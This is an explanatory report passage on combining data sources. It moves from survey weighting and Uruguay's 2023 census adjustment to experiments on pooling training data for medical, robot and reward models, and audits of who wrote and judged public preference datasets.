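Strong selection can also make the model of little use. With the selection in the first test, Hyllienmark and Strandell would have needed to sample 113 of the missing people to estimate those people's total income with a standard error of 1 per cent. When the source contained only the 70 per cent of people with the highest incomes, the estimate was still unbiased, but they would have needed to sample 2,386 of the 2,951 missing people to reach the same standard error.

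This approach does not assume that missing people resemble covered people, but statisticians must have a list of the whole population and be able to tell exactly who is in the source. Hyllienmark and Strandell write that many data sources at several national statistical offices allow this, and that sources with the necessary identifiers are not uncommon in northern Europe. The source must also record the right values. Hyllienmark and Strandell did not study nonresponse, since everyone selected for the sample in the simulations answered, but they suggest that an agency with a smaller sample could spend more on persuading each person to take part. If the people a source misses are also likely to refuse an interview, part of the gap will remain.

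Kim and Tam tested their own version on real data by combining an Australian agricultural census, to which 85 per cent of farms had responded, with a survey from the year before. Totals from the census responses alone were much too low, while the combined estimates agreed with the official figures. That agreement is weaker support than it seems, because the official figures came from the same census, after statisticians had filled in missing answers.

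### Adjusting with a reference sample

Often no random sample includes the question of interest. Statisticians may then use a reference sample, which is a random sample that records characteristics such as age and education but not the answer they want. Yang and Kim (2020), in *Statistical Data Integration in Survey Sampling*, describe a case from 2005. The Pew Research Center had data on voting and drinking from 9,301 people, whom eight suppliers had recruited without random sampling. A government health survey did not include the same questions, but it recorded many of the same characteristics for 441,456 people. The pooled Pew data still differed considerably from the health survey in age, education, home ownership and the share of retirees.

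Three methods use a reference sample to correct for such differences, and the town can illustrate them. Suppose that 400 of the 800 easy-to-reach people volunteer for a survey, and half of them say yes. Only 20 of the 200 hard-to-reach people volunteer, and 16 of them say yes. The raw result is 216 out of 420, or 51.4 per cent, while the true rate is 56 per cent. A reference sample of 100 people shows that a fifth of the town is hard to reach, but it contains no answers to the survey question.

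In matching, the statistician finds the volunteer most similar to each person in the reference sample and uses that volunteer's answer for that person. If 80 people are matched to volunteers of whom 50 per cent said yes, and 20 to volunteers of whom 80 per cent said yes, the estimate is 56 per cent yes. Matching assumes that people with the same recorded characteristics would give similar answers whether or not they volunteer.

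With selection weights, the statistician compares the volunteers with the reference sample to estimate each volunteer's chance of taking part. In this example, the chance is a half for one group and a tenth for the other, so the weights are 2 and 10. The weighted number of yes answers is 200 × 2 + 16 × 10, or 560 out of 1,000. The method assumes that the estimated chances are right, that everyone has some chance of taking part, and that among people with the same recorded characteristics, taking part is unrelated to the answer. If some chances are close to zero, a few volunteers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unstable.

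The doubly robust estimator combines predictions with selection weights:

$$\hat{\bar{Y}} = \frac{1}{N}\left[\sum_{\text{reference sample}} d_i\,\hat{y}_i \;+\; \sum_{\text{volunteers}} \frac{y_i - \hat{y}_i}{\hat{\pi}_i}\right]$$

Here $d_i$ is the number of people that each member of the reference sample represents, and $\hat{\pi}_i$ is a volunteer's estimated chance of taking part. If the prediction model wrongly predicts 50 per cent for everyone but the estimated chances are right, the weighted errors among the volunteers add 6 points and the result is 56. If the predictions are right and the estimated chances are wrong, the errors average zero in each group and the result is again 56. But if the prediction is 50 per cent for everyone and the estimated chance of taking part is also the same for everyone, the result is 51.4, the same as without any adjustment.

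The name "doubly robust" can suggest more protection than the method gives. Matching, selection weights and the doubly robust estimator all assume that the recorded characteristics account for any link between taking part and the answer. Suppose that 12 of the 20 hard-to-reach volunteers say yes instead of 16, because the people who volunteer are less inclined to say yes than their neighbours. All three methods will then give 52 per cent, but their agreement will not be evidence that the estimate is right. Anyone who weights AI raters to match a population makes the same assumption.

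The methods also fail if some people have no chance of taking part. Yang and Kim suggest looking for such people by comparing the volunteers with the reference sample, but this works only for characteristics recorded for both. In Lohr's test, a comparison by race would not have revealed that the telephone sample excluded every family without a telephone. She cites Mercer, Lau and Kennedy's argument that a rich set of characteristics matters far more than the choice of adjustment method.

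### Uruguay's 2023 census

Uruguay's statistical institute had to use both extra records and weights after its 2023 census missed an estimated 10.3 per cent of the population, compared with about 4 per cent in 2011. *Weighting a Census as a Non-Probability Sample* (Ferreira and Goyeneche, 2026) reports that, according to a follow-up survey, the census missed about 18 per cent of people in the poorest areas of Montevideo and 3 per cent in the richest. It also missed about 14 to 15 per cent of people aged 25 to 35, and it missed rural residents at about twice the national rate.

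The institute added about 350,000 people from administrative records, choosing those who had recently dealt with a government agency. This brought the total into line with the follow-up survey. But the records gave only sex, age and a rough location, and none of the census's hundred or so other variables. The institute also could not place most of the added people in a household.

Ferreira and Goyeneche also argue that administrative records can reproduce the bias of the census fieldwork. People who work informally have less contact with the state, so agencies are less likely to have records of them. The institute had also trained the models it used to determine where people lived on census data, to predict whether the census had counted someone. Such a model may learn which people census staff tend to find. Where address records were poor, the models also tended to place people from the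 countryside and irregular settlements in larger towns.

They did not measure how much each of these contributed, but the rural figures support these explanations. In scattered rural areas, the combined data implied that the census had missed less than 4 per cent of people, while the follow-up survey and field reports suggested about 20 per cent.

The institute therefore weighted the households that the census had counted, based on estimates of coverage in about 4,500 small areas. Households could answer online, but staff still had to visit them to confirm the address. The institute used the share of online forms that staff managed to connect to a home as a measure of how easy it was to make contact in each area. If that share was 80 per cent, the institute assumed that the census had reached about 80 per cent of the other households too, and gave each counted household a weight of 1/0.8,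 or 1.25. It capped these weights at 2.5.

It then adjusted the weights to match the combined census on sex, age and department, the largest administrative division. It did not use smaller places because the records were unreliable there. This makes the estimator doubly robust. The small areas provide the chances of being counted, and the demographic totals provide the prediction model.

Weighting raised the estimated number of people in informal settlements by 22 per cent, from 4.5 to 5.5 per cent of the population, and the rural share from 4.1 to 5.0 per cent. Housing figures changed less. For example, the share of people in homes built of inadequate materials rose from 17.3 to 18.1 per cent, which implies a rate of about 24 per cent among the people the census had missed.

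The direction of these changes is credible, because the census had missed the most people in poor areas. The estimated coverage rates also agreed with the follow-up survey nationally and for broad areas. But a follow-up survey can miss the same people as the census, and this one did not test the housing figures for the people the census missed. Those figures assume that missed households live like counted households in the same small area. If the poorest families in each area were the hardest to find, the weighted figures still understate deprivation. Ferreira and Goyeneche accept that such differences may remain, and that internet access may distort the measure of contact.

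The institute had no basis for adjusting the count of people experiencing homelessness, which a ministry had carried out separately in 2023. It gave each person counted a weight of one, in effect treating the count as complete.

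## Experiments that add a dataset to training

When a statistician adds a source to a survey, a formula fixes how much each record counts, but the effect of adding a dataset to a model's training data depends on what the model learns from it, which is hard to predict. Researchers can measure that effect by training one model on a single source and an otherwise identical model on that source plus another, then testing both on the same new cases. Auditors can count the people and tasks in each dataset, but those counts don't show whether adding a dataset made the model better or worse.

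An added dataset can raise average accuracy while making the model less accurate for a small group. Suppose a test covers 900 people from one group and 100 from another, and the added dataset raises accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent in the large group but lowers it from 70 to 50 per cent in the small one. Average accuracy still rises, from 79 to 81.5 per cent. Researchers therefore also report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the group where it is lowest, which in this example falls from 70 to 50 per cent.

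### Adding a second hospital

*When More is Less* (Compton, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) took four public collections of chest X-rays, treated each as one hospital, and trained models to detect various diseases. It compared models trained on one hospital's images with models trained on images from two, and tested both on new images from the two hospitals. The patients with and without the disease at each hospital formed four groups, and worst-group accuracy was the lowest accuracy among them. Adding the second hospital's images lowered worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 cases.

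The test's design favoured pooling, because half of the groups came from the second hospital and the single-hospital models had never seen an image from it. In survey terms, the second hospital filled a gap, yet accuracy for the worst-served group often fell. Some of the gains in the other 61 cases came from having more images. When Compton and colleagues cut each pool to the size of the original dataset, worst-group accuracy fell in 51 per cent of cases.

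### How pooling creates a false cue

Compton and colleagues attribute the losses to a cue that appears only when the datasets are pooled. Fluid around the lungs shows in 40 per cent of the images in CheXpert and 6 per cent of those in PadChest, two of the four collections. Images from the two also look different for reasons unrelated to disease, such as the type of scanner. Within one hospital, the typical look of its images doesn't help predict who is ill. In the pool, an image that looks like CheXpert is nearly seven times as likely to show fluid as one that looks like PadChest. Training strengthens any pattern that improves predictions, so the model learns to recognise the hospital.

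An unclear PadChest image might show signs that are twice as common in patients with fluid as in patients without it. A model trained only on CheXpert starts from odds of 40 to 60, doubles them to 80 to 60, and estimates a 57 per cent chance of fluid. A model trained on both collections detects that the image is from PadChest, starts from odds of 6 to 94, and estimates an 11 per cent chance, so it classifies the patient as healthy. That is usually right, because PadChest has about 16 images without fluid for each one with it, and average accuracy on PadChest may well rise. But the model trained on both collections misses more patients with fluid than the CheXpert-only model does.

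The experiments support this account. A neural network could distinguish two of the collections from the other two with 99.6 per cent accuracy, using only the central 8 by 8 pixels of each image. In 37 of the 47 cases with a loss, accuracy rose in groups where guessing from the hospital gives the right answer and fell in groups where it gives the wrong one. For most diseases, adding a hospital also did more harm the lower its disease rate was relative to the first hospital's.

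If different disease rates create the cue, making the rates equal should weaken it. Compton and colleagues equalized the rates by discarding images of patients without the disease from the hospital with the lower rate. In the 47 cases where pooling had hurt performance, the balanced pool beat the unbalanced one 45 times but beat the single hospital's data only 33 times. In the 61 cases where pooling had helped, balancing made the result worse 26 times, probably because it discarded data. Different disease rates therefore seem to explain many but not all of the losses.

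### Which source to add

Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, describe a more general trade-off. More training data usually improves a model, but data from a different population can make it fit its intended patients less well. They trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals. They mainly measured the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Random guessing scores 0.5. Adding the same hospital's data to training raised this probability by 0.08 at one hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at another.

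The researchers chose between sources by training a simple classifier to tell one hospital's patients from another's. The more easily the classifier could separate them, the more the patients differed. At one hospital, adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised the model's score from 0.842 to 0.855, while adding data from the three least similar lowered it to 0.826. Differences in patients' age, sex and race did not reliably predict how well a model trained at one hospital would work at another.

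This result seems to contradict the approach of the 1997 US survey because the two had different target populations. Shen and colleagues wanted a model for one hospital's own patients, so data from similar patients helped most. The survey's designers sent interviewers to the homes least like those they could already telephone. A developer who wants a model to serve people missing from the first source also needs a source that differs from it, and so has to accept more risk of a false cue.

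Shen and colleagues got erratic results for the worst-served patients. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised worst-group accuracy from 0.58 to 0.83 at one hospital and cut it from 0.75 to 0.50 at another. They think the fall was probably due to the groups being small.

### Robots trained on fragmented data

Robot training data are especially prone to false cues, because each laboratory tends to record its own tasks from its own camera positions. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) studied Open X-Embodiment, a collection of such datasets with more than a million recordings. In a simulator, they told three models trained on the collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three reached for a drinks can instead, as in a task from a different dataset in the collection.

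They also worked out how strongly an irrelevant feature, such as the camera position, can become tied to the task. For two equally large datasets that share no camera positions and no tasks, the strength of the tie on a scale from 0 to 1 is

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

$C$ measures the variety within the two datasets. It is the sum of four entropies, one for the camera positions and one for the tasks in each dataset. If each dataset has one camera position and one task, $C$ is 0 and the tie is 1, so the task can be predicted exactly from the camera position. If each has two equally common positions and two equally common tasks, every entropy is 1 bit, $C$ is 4 and the tie is 0.5. With four of each, $C$ is 8 and the tie is 1/3. More variety within the datasets weakens the tie, but the tie can disappear only if the datasets overlap, because otherwise the camera position still identifies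 the dataset a recording came from.

Xing and colleagues tested this with a real robot arm. They trained a model on one task filmed from one position and a second task filmed from another, then swapped the positions. The robot succeeded in only 20 per cent of trials, and often performed the task paired with that camera position in training instead of the one in the instruction. The researchers then added recordings of a third task filmed from both positions. The robot stopped choosing its task by the camera position, and success on the swapped combinations rose to 75 per cent, although the new recordings included neither of those combinations.

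The wrong kind of variety did harm in one simulation. Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from 2 to 10 but gave each task its own position. Success on new combinations of task and position fell to zero, even though the second dataset was much more diverse when judged by its number of camera positions.

When training datasets overlap, the shared cases can teach a model to ignore where a case came from, whereas in surveys with overlapping frames, statisticians have to reduce the weight of people who could be selected more than once.

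### False cues in preference data

Preference datasets also differ in who wrote the prompts, which models wrote the responses and who judged them, so a pool of them could contain similar cues. *AIR* (2025) describes an experiment where half of the responses came from one model and half from elsewhere. In one version, responses from either source could be preferred or rejected. In two others, all the preferred responses came from one source and all the rejected ones from the other. Every version had the same share of responses from each source, but the two that separated the sources gave much worse results. *AIR* hypothesises that the model learned to recognise superficial signs of a response's source instead of learning what made a response better.

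Conflicting judgements may have a similar effect. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng et al., 2025) reports that reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant features such as text format. The paper describes this as an early observation that needs more study. One possible reason is that if one dataset's raters prefer long answers and another's prefer short ones, a model can fit both only by finding a feature that separates the datasets.

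### Raw and curated preference pairs

Liu and colleagues at Skywork AI also ran one of the largest tests of pooling for reward models. They gathered 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources. Annotators used search engines and AI models to check a small part of this data. AI judges then labelled more pairs, using similar human-checked pairs as examples. After each of eight rounds, the researchers trained reward models on the pairs collected so far and averaged the models' scores on a set of tests. Most of these tests involve picking the better response.

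| Training pairs | Score at the start | Score after eight rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 70.0 | 72.2 |
| Filtered by AI without human guidance | 71.0 | 74.2 |
| Filtered with human guidance | 71.0 | 79.0 |
| Filtered with human guidance, plus pairs with reversed labels | 73.0 | 83.0 |

The last row includes pairs whose original labels the annotators or AI judges thought were reversed. The filtered sets were smaller than the raw ones, so their advantage can't come from having more data. Liu and colleagues then trained on a further 12 million raw pairs, and the resulting model was no better than the one they started with.

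In a separate comparison, they trained one reward model on each of 39 public datasets and another on all of them together. The pool scored 68.9 and the best single dataset 69.4, which they take as evidence that simply adding more preference pairs does not work. The results can also be read more favourably. The pool scored 3.2 points above the median, beating 36 of the datasets, tying with one and losing to only two, both of which are themselves mixtures. A developer who could not tell in advance which dataset was best would have done well to pool them all, much as an average of polls is usually safer than one poll picked at random.

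They also tested whether combining reward models makes a better filter. Each filter kept pairs when its preference matched the original label, and people judged a sample of the kept pairs. People agreed with the label in 69 per cent of the pairs kept by one of the company's older reward models, 72 per cent of those kept by another, and 71 per cent of those kept by the two combined. The models come from the same series, so they probably make many of the same mistakes, and a match between them adds little.

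Combining two newer models worked slightly better. People agreed 78 per cent of the time with the pairs kept by the first model, which was trained on AI judges' labels, and 84 per cent of the time with those kept by the second, which was trained only on human-checked labels. Using both models raised agreement to 86 per cent. The combination may have helped because the models' training labels differed, but switching from the older models to the one trained on human-checked labels improved the filter far more than combining models did.

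### Mixtures that beat a single dataset

Other experiments have found clear gains from mixing. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data is the Algorithm*, combined parts of five public preference datasets into one called UltraMix. They used it for direct preference optimisation, which trains a chat model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. UltraMix was 30 per cent smaller than TuluDPO, the best of the five, but all eight models they tested averaged 1.1 to 2.5 points higher over 14 benchmarks when trained on UltraMix. A version of Llama averaged 56.04, compared with 53.96 for TuluDPO.

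UltraMix also kept much of the benefit of a specialised source. A dataset of only coding pairs gave Llama the best score on a coding test, 70.7 per cent, but an overall average of just 50.2. UltraMix scored 69.1 on the same coding test, compared with 67.2 for TuluDPO, without the same loss on other tests.

Only some of the total gain can come from combining sources, because 81 per cent of UltraMix comes from TuluDPO. Djuhera and colleagues also discarded pairs in which a separate reward model scored the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Applying this filter to TuluDPO alone raised Llama's average to 54.94, an increase equal to almost half of the total gain. The rest could come from the other four datasets or from further selection by quality and type of task. Without the reward filter, the mixture scored 52.86, which is lower than TuluDPO by itself.

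Their experiment also shows the value of a small, targeted addition. An early version of the dataset had too few information-seeking and reasoning prompts. Adding 3,000 pairs, mostly to correct this, raised Llama's average score by 0.7 points, although these pairs made up less than 2 per cent of the final dataset. However, the researchers chose what to add after seeing weak benchmark results, then used the same benchmarks to judge the improvement.

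Plain mixing can help too. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) compared three training sets of 10,000 pairs each, one of which combined 5,000 counselling pairs with 5,000 from another dataset. The mixed set produced the reward model with the best average accuracy over a counselling test and RewardBench, a general test of reward models. Because the sets were the same size, extra data does not explain the result. The mixed set's advantage is less surprising given that the average covered both counselling and general tasks. If the target population includes both, that is a good reason to train on both.

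### Scores and coverage

A higher score shows that a model does better on the test's own examples, which may have the same gaps as the training data. In the 39-dataset comparison, one test uses votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare two models' answers. The best training set for that test, with a score of 69.4, also came from Chatbot Arena, but it averaged only 61.7 over all seven tests. The pool of all datasets included those votes but scored 65.5 on the Arena test, perhaps because larger datasets outweighed them. Whether the Arena votes look valuable depends on which test a developer trusts, and neither score shows what people who never visit such a website prefer.

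Curation can raise scores while narrowing coverage. Liu and colleagues told annotators to prioritise objective, uncontroversial pairs and to discard any they could not decide on. Their later filter dropped or reversed many pairs whose labels conflicted with the predictions of a reward model trained on those annotators' judgements. This removes mistakes, but it can also remove the judgements of people with unusual preferences. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their rules may not fully capture minority preferences. Fewer than 20 annotators took part, and more than 95 per cent of the pairs are in English. Djuhera and colleagues acknowledge that UltraMix inherits the coverage gaps of its sources.

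A score can also fall as coverage improves. In *PrefMoE*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used people's comparisons of short movement sequences to train simulated robots to run. They kept the number of comparisons the same but took them from 10, 25, 50 or 100 crowd workers. With ordinary reward models, the robots ran worse as the number of workers grew, because the workers judged by different standards and one model had to average them. A reward model that weighted its four specialised parts differently for each sequence did about equally well with any number of workers. With 10 workers its advantage over the best ordinary model was negligible, but with 100 it scored 84.3 against 77.4.

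Those scores measured how well the simulated robots ran, not how well the reward model reflected the workers' views. A hundred workers probably represent crowd workers' opinions better than ten do, but a developer who chose the dataset by its score with an ordinary reward model would have kept the data from ten workers.

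## Audits of preference datasets: shared prompts, responses and raters

A test score can favour a narrow dataset over a broader one, so a developer has to audit the data to find out whom and what a pool covers. This means tracing where the prompts, responses and judgements in each dataset came from. Each of the three has its own sampling frame, and different teams can build datasets that share one or more of these frames.

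The table traces eight public datasets to their sources. According to *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), crowdworkers made the first, HH-RLHF, by talking to a single model and choosing between its answers, while the second, Stanford Human Preferences, consists of questions and comments that people wrote on Reddit.

| Dataset | Prompts | Responses | Judgements |
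|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers | One model | Crowdworkers |
| Stanford Human Preferences | Reddit users | Reddit users | Reddit users |
| UltraFeedback | Six instruction datasets, including ShareGPT | 17 models | GPT-4 |
| PRISM | Participants | 21 models | 1,500 participants |
| HelpSteer2 | Mostly ShareGPT | Six models and some people | Workers hired through Scale AI |
| Skywork 80K | Mostly Llama models | Mostly Llama models | Mostly ArmoRM, a reward model |
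| HelpSteer3 | ShareGPT and WildChat | 17 models | Workers hired through Scale AI and Translated |
| Community Alignment | A preset list and the raters | One model, told to vary its answers | Workers on a data-labelling platform |

### Prompts from the same chat logs

ShareGPT, a collection of about 90,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had volunteered by April 2023, appears three times in the table. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) took 20,000 of its 63,967 prompts from ShareGPT, and HelpSteer2 took most of its prompts from it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used ShareGPT for its coding and multilingual prompts, which make up 42 per cent of the dataset. ShareGPT also enters a fourth dataset indirectly, because *Skywork-Reward* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) included 7,221 pairs from HelpSteer2 in Skywork 80K.

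If a developer combines UltraFeedback, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, more than a third of the prompts will come from ShareGPT. A ShareGPT request could enter the pool through any of the three datasets, while a request written for PRISM could enter only PRISM. These extra chances give more weight to the requests that were easiest to collect, as happens with overlapping survey frames, unless the developer applies multiplicity weights.

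Some of the overlap consists of exact repeats, which a simple search for duplicates would find. Concatenating HelpSteer2 and Skywork 80K, for example, counts thousands of comparisons twice. The rest is harder to detect, because two teams that sample different conversations from one log produce no duplicates but still cover the same users. The dataset papers list their sources but do not count the prompts the datasets share, so the amount of double counting is unknown.

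Wang and colleagues took their general and science prompts from a different log, WildChat, to avoid overlap with HelpSteer2. WildChat is larger, with a million conversations, and runs to April 2024. Using it prevents double counting, but Wang and colleagues describe the two logs as similar in kind, so it adds less coverage than its size might suggest. Both logs miss people who do not use such chatbots or do not share their conversations, and neither contains any type of request that people began to make after April 2024.

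Filtering narrows the logs further. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) also used WildChat to build Infinity-Chat, the set of 26,070 open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They kept only the first message of single-exchange conversations, and only if it was in English, inoffensive and between 15 and 200 characters long. These rules exclude, for example, a request for advice with a long contract pasted in.

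About 73 per cent of the pairs in Skywork 80K come from Magpie, a family of datasets made by giving Llama models only the marker that opens a user's turn and letting them generate a plausible request. The sampling frame for these pairs is therefore whatever a Llama model tends to generate in the user's place. Liu and colleagues then favoured mathematics and coding, because they wanted a small dataset that targeted those skills. Half of the Magpie pairs they kept are mathematical and 1.3 per cent are creative writing, whereas 58 per cent of the open-ended requests in Infinity-Chat are for creative content. The two datasets use different categories, and Infinity-Chat leaves out questions with a single right answer, but the difference is large enough to matter to a developer whose users mainly want help with writing.

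Repeating a prompt deliberately can be useful because it adds raters. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so an analyst can see how far people disagree about the same choice. Accidental repeats mostly give a prompt more weight in the data.

### Responses from many models

UltraFeedback and HelpSteer3 each used 17 models to write responses, and no model appears in both lists. A pool of the two would therefore include responses from 34 models, built by more than a dozen developers. That count doesn't show how well the pool covers the range of responses, because it doesn't measure whether raters see answers that differ in ways people care about.

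*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, which introduced Community Alignment, compares the answers people want with the answers models give. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people, with nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests, such as for travel advice, and chose among four responses to each. One response was a Llama model's ordinary answer. The researchers prepared the other three to represent the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. One scale ran from secular to traditional values, and another from self-expression to "survival" values, which put economic and physical security first. The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 models and used GPT-4o to place the answers on these scales.

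In all five countries, people's choices spread widely across both scales. The models' English answers almost all fell on the secular and self-expression sides, and only 41 per cent of people scored within the range the models covered. When a model wrote four answers to a request, the number a rater usually sees, at least one expressed traditional values for an average of 15 per cent of requests, and at least one expressed survival values for 30 per cent. If someone writes about a bereavement and all four answers are secular, a rater who would have preferred a religious answer can't express that preference, and recruiting more religious raters will not help.

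The 41 per cent figure is approximate because people chose from prepared answers while the models wrote freely, and GPT-4o's labels matched the researchers' only 80 to 91 per cent of the time. The study also covers only two dimensions of values. Still, labelling errors at that rate could hardly put 21 models on the same side of both scales by chance. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and some models gave more traditional answers in Hindi. Collecting responses in more languages may therefore widen coverage more than adding English responses from another model.

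Jiang and colleagues looked for the same problem without considering values. They had 25 models answer 100 open-ended requests 50 times each, and converted every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Two embeddings that point in the same direction have a similarity of 1. Answers to the same request from two different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the models, while randomly paired answers scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used several of the same phrases when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases, and two models from the Qwen family wrote an identical motto for a self-help page.

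Random pairs of answers are a poor comparison because they may be about unrelated topics, such as a new religion and the effects of extra oxygen in the air. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the similarity of answers that respond to the same request but express different ideas. Across responses from 43 of the first study's models, the typical similarity was 0.70 to 0.72. The least similar pairs of models in the first study therefore scored about the same as two answers with different ideas on one topic.

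Some excess similarity remains. Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas exceeded 0.8, compared with about 61 per cent of same-request pairs in one of the original tests. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that this part of the effect is real. They also point out that nobody had collected people's answers to the same requests, so the measurements can't show that models are more alike than people. They tried to collect such answers from crowdworkers but suspected that AI had written most of them.

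The lack of a human comparison matters less for someone building a preference dataset, because raters can choose only among the answers they are shown. One of the requests was for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 answers from 15 newer models, and 80.5 per cent compared time to a river. If a builder drew four of these answers at random, all four would use a river about 42 per cent of the time ($0.805^4$). The river is a very old metaphor, and people might well use it just as often, but raters who saw four river metaphors could show only which wording they preferred.

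Dataset builders can get more varied answers by asking a model for them. Community Alignment told a single model to write four responses representing diverse values, which raised the share of requests with at least one answer expressing traditional values from 15 to 60 per cent, and the share with at least one expressing survival values from 30 to 53 per cent. Simply rewording the prompt has a smaller effect. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models for unusual metaphors, the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, but the number of distinct ideas did not clearly increase.

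### Who the raters are

Rater pools differ more visibly than response pools. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judged responses for HelpSteer3, but 85 per cent of the raters for its general questions were in the United States, Britain or Canada, as were 86 per cent for science. The coding raters were more spread out, with 25 per cent in the United States, 20 per cent in India and 15 per cent in Egypt. Most of the variety came from the multilingual part, which makes up a fifth of the dataset and covers 13 languages. Pooling these parts does not give each question a global set of raters, since those in Egypt, for example, mostly judged code.

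PRISM's participants came from 75 countries, according to a 2026 survey of the statistics of reinforcement learning from human feedback, but only 1 per cent of PRISM's comparisons are in a language other than English. In Community Alignment the share is 66 per cent, and the participants came from only five countries. HH-RLHF, UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2 are entirely in English. The ranking of these datasets by diversity depends on the measure used, and a developer who wanted Hindi speakers in India would choose a different dataset from one who wanted English speakers in many countries.

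Much less is known about raters' education. Wang and colleagues required a relevant degree for the science questions and software engineering work experience for the coding questions. These requirements are sensible if the aim is to find correct answers, but they narrow the range of people whose preferences the judgements reflect.

Concatenation can also undo the care that went into recruitment, because some raters did far more work than others.

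| Dataset | Raters | Comparisons | Average per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | 169,352 | 1,473 |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 27,172 | 18 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 233,319 | 65 |

If a developer stacked these three datasets, the average HH-RLHF crowdworker would count about 80 times as much as the average PRISM participant. PRISM would supply 29 per cent of the raters but only 6 per cent of the comparisons.

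The companies that hire raters are also a sampling frame. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) used raters from the data-labelling company Scale AI, which later supplied the raters for 80 per cent of HelpSteer3. In HelpSteer3's multilingual part, where a company called Translated managed the raters, judgements were milder than in the rest, with more near ties. The HelpSteer3 paper suggests that Scale AI might have trained its raters to give stronger verdicts, or that the multilingual requests were easier. Neither explanation is enough alone. HelpSteer2's raters also worked through Scale AI, yet they gave mild verdicts. HelpSteer3's coding prompts came from ShareGPT, as the multilingual ones did, but drew strong verdicts.

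Filtering, as well as recruitment, left a gap in both HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3. For HelpSteer2, three to five people judged most pairs of responses. The researchers kept the three most similar judgements for each pair, dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where even those three differed widely, and left out of training the 22 per cent of the remainder that had no overall winner. This raised agreement among raters from 0.49 to 0.88, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. As with the filtering for Skywork-Reward-V2, the procedure can remove real disagreement along with mistakes. HelpSteer3's makers followed much the same procedure, so pooling the two datasets does not restore the contested comparisons.

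### Preferences that recur and preferences that conflict

In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) looked for patterns in the choices recorded in seven preference datasets, after removing questions with objectively correct answers. They trained a small neural network to find recurring differences between the two responses in a pair, and had a language model describe each difference. They then estimated how much each difference changed a response's chance of being chosen. They controlled for length because a preference for longer answers is already well known in such data.

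In many datasets, raters also liked direct answers that stayed on topic and responses with headings and lists. In Community Alignment, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered a response's chance of winning by 48 points. On LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), using headings, lists and bold type raised it by 19 points.

Pooling would preserve these shared tastes, which are biases only if users don't share them to the same degree. If raters like lists because they have dozens of answers to skim, for example, every dataset is biased in the same direction. Even within Community Alignment, Movva and colleagues estimate that 18 per cent of raters prefer paragraphs. A model trained with a single reward score for everyone will usually give those people lists.

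The order of the responses may matter too. In HelpSteer2, raters preferred the second response in 41.6 per cent of pairs and the first in 36.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues suspect that the response raters read last made a stronger impression, or that better models happened to write more of the second responses. Dataset builders can easily cancel this bias by showing each pair in both orders.

On many other features, raters in different datasets wanted opposite things.

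| Feature of a response | Raters favoured it in | Raters disliked it in |
|---|---|---|
| Flippant jokes | Reddit data, LMArena | HH-RLHF |
| Informal, expressive tone | LMArena | PRISM |
| A critical stance that stresses harms | Reddit data | Community Alignment |
| Refusing a dangerous or illegal request | HH-RLHF | LMArena |

These preferences have opposite signs, as errors must to cancel when datasets are pooled, but cancelling helps only if they are errors. Suppose that 70 per cent of the raters in one dataset prefer a joking answer and 30 per cent in another do. An equal mixture gives 50 per cent, which describes neither group. With nine records from the first dataset for every one from the second, the figure is 66 per cent, which reflects the sizes of the datasets as much as anyone's preferences. Movva and colleagues warn that such mixtures may cancel preferences out or change a model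 in unexpected ways. For example, the model might learn to recognise the dataset, which is the kind of false cue described earlier.

However, the disagreement may come from the settings rather than from differences between the raters themselves. The same person can enjoy a joke on Reddit and be annoyed by one from an AI model that is supposed to help with a tax form. The datasets differ in their prompts and responses as well as their raters, and no group of people judged the same material in both settings. If a developer's users are in only one setting, averaging over settings is as unhelpful as averaging over people.

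In other cases a developer may decide that one side is wrong. A refusal lowered a response's chance of winning on LMArena by 31 points, but Movva and colleagues found that the winning answer was often unsafe in the pairs with the clearest refusals. Adding HH-RLHF, whose raters usually preferred a refusal, would dilute these votes without correcting them. Movva and colleagues instead reversed the labels on the worst cases. This is a decision about the target population rather than a statistical correction, because it requires judging that some visitors' preferences should not count.

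A preference can also come from the way a dataset's builders generated the responses. In Community Alignment, mentioning environmental sustainability lowered a response's chance of winning by 34 points, although three-quarters of the raters placed themselves in the political centre or on the left. The examples suggest that these responses lost because sustainability was usually irrelevant to the request. The builders had told a model to express diverse values, and it sometimes did so when the user hadn't asked for them. A reward model trained on these pairs might penalise mentions of sustainability even when a user raises the subject.

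### AI judges

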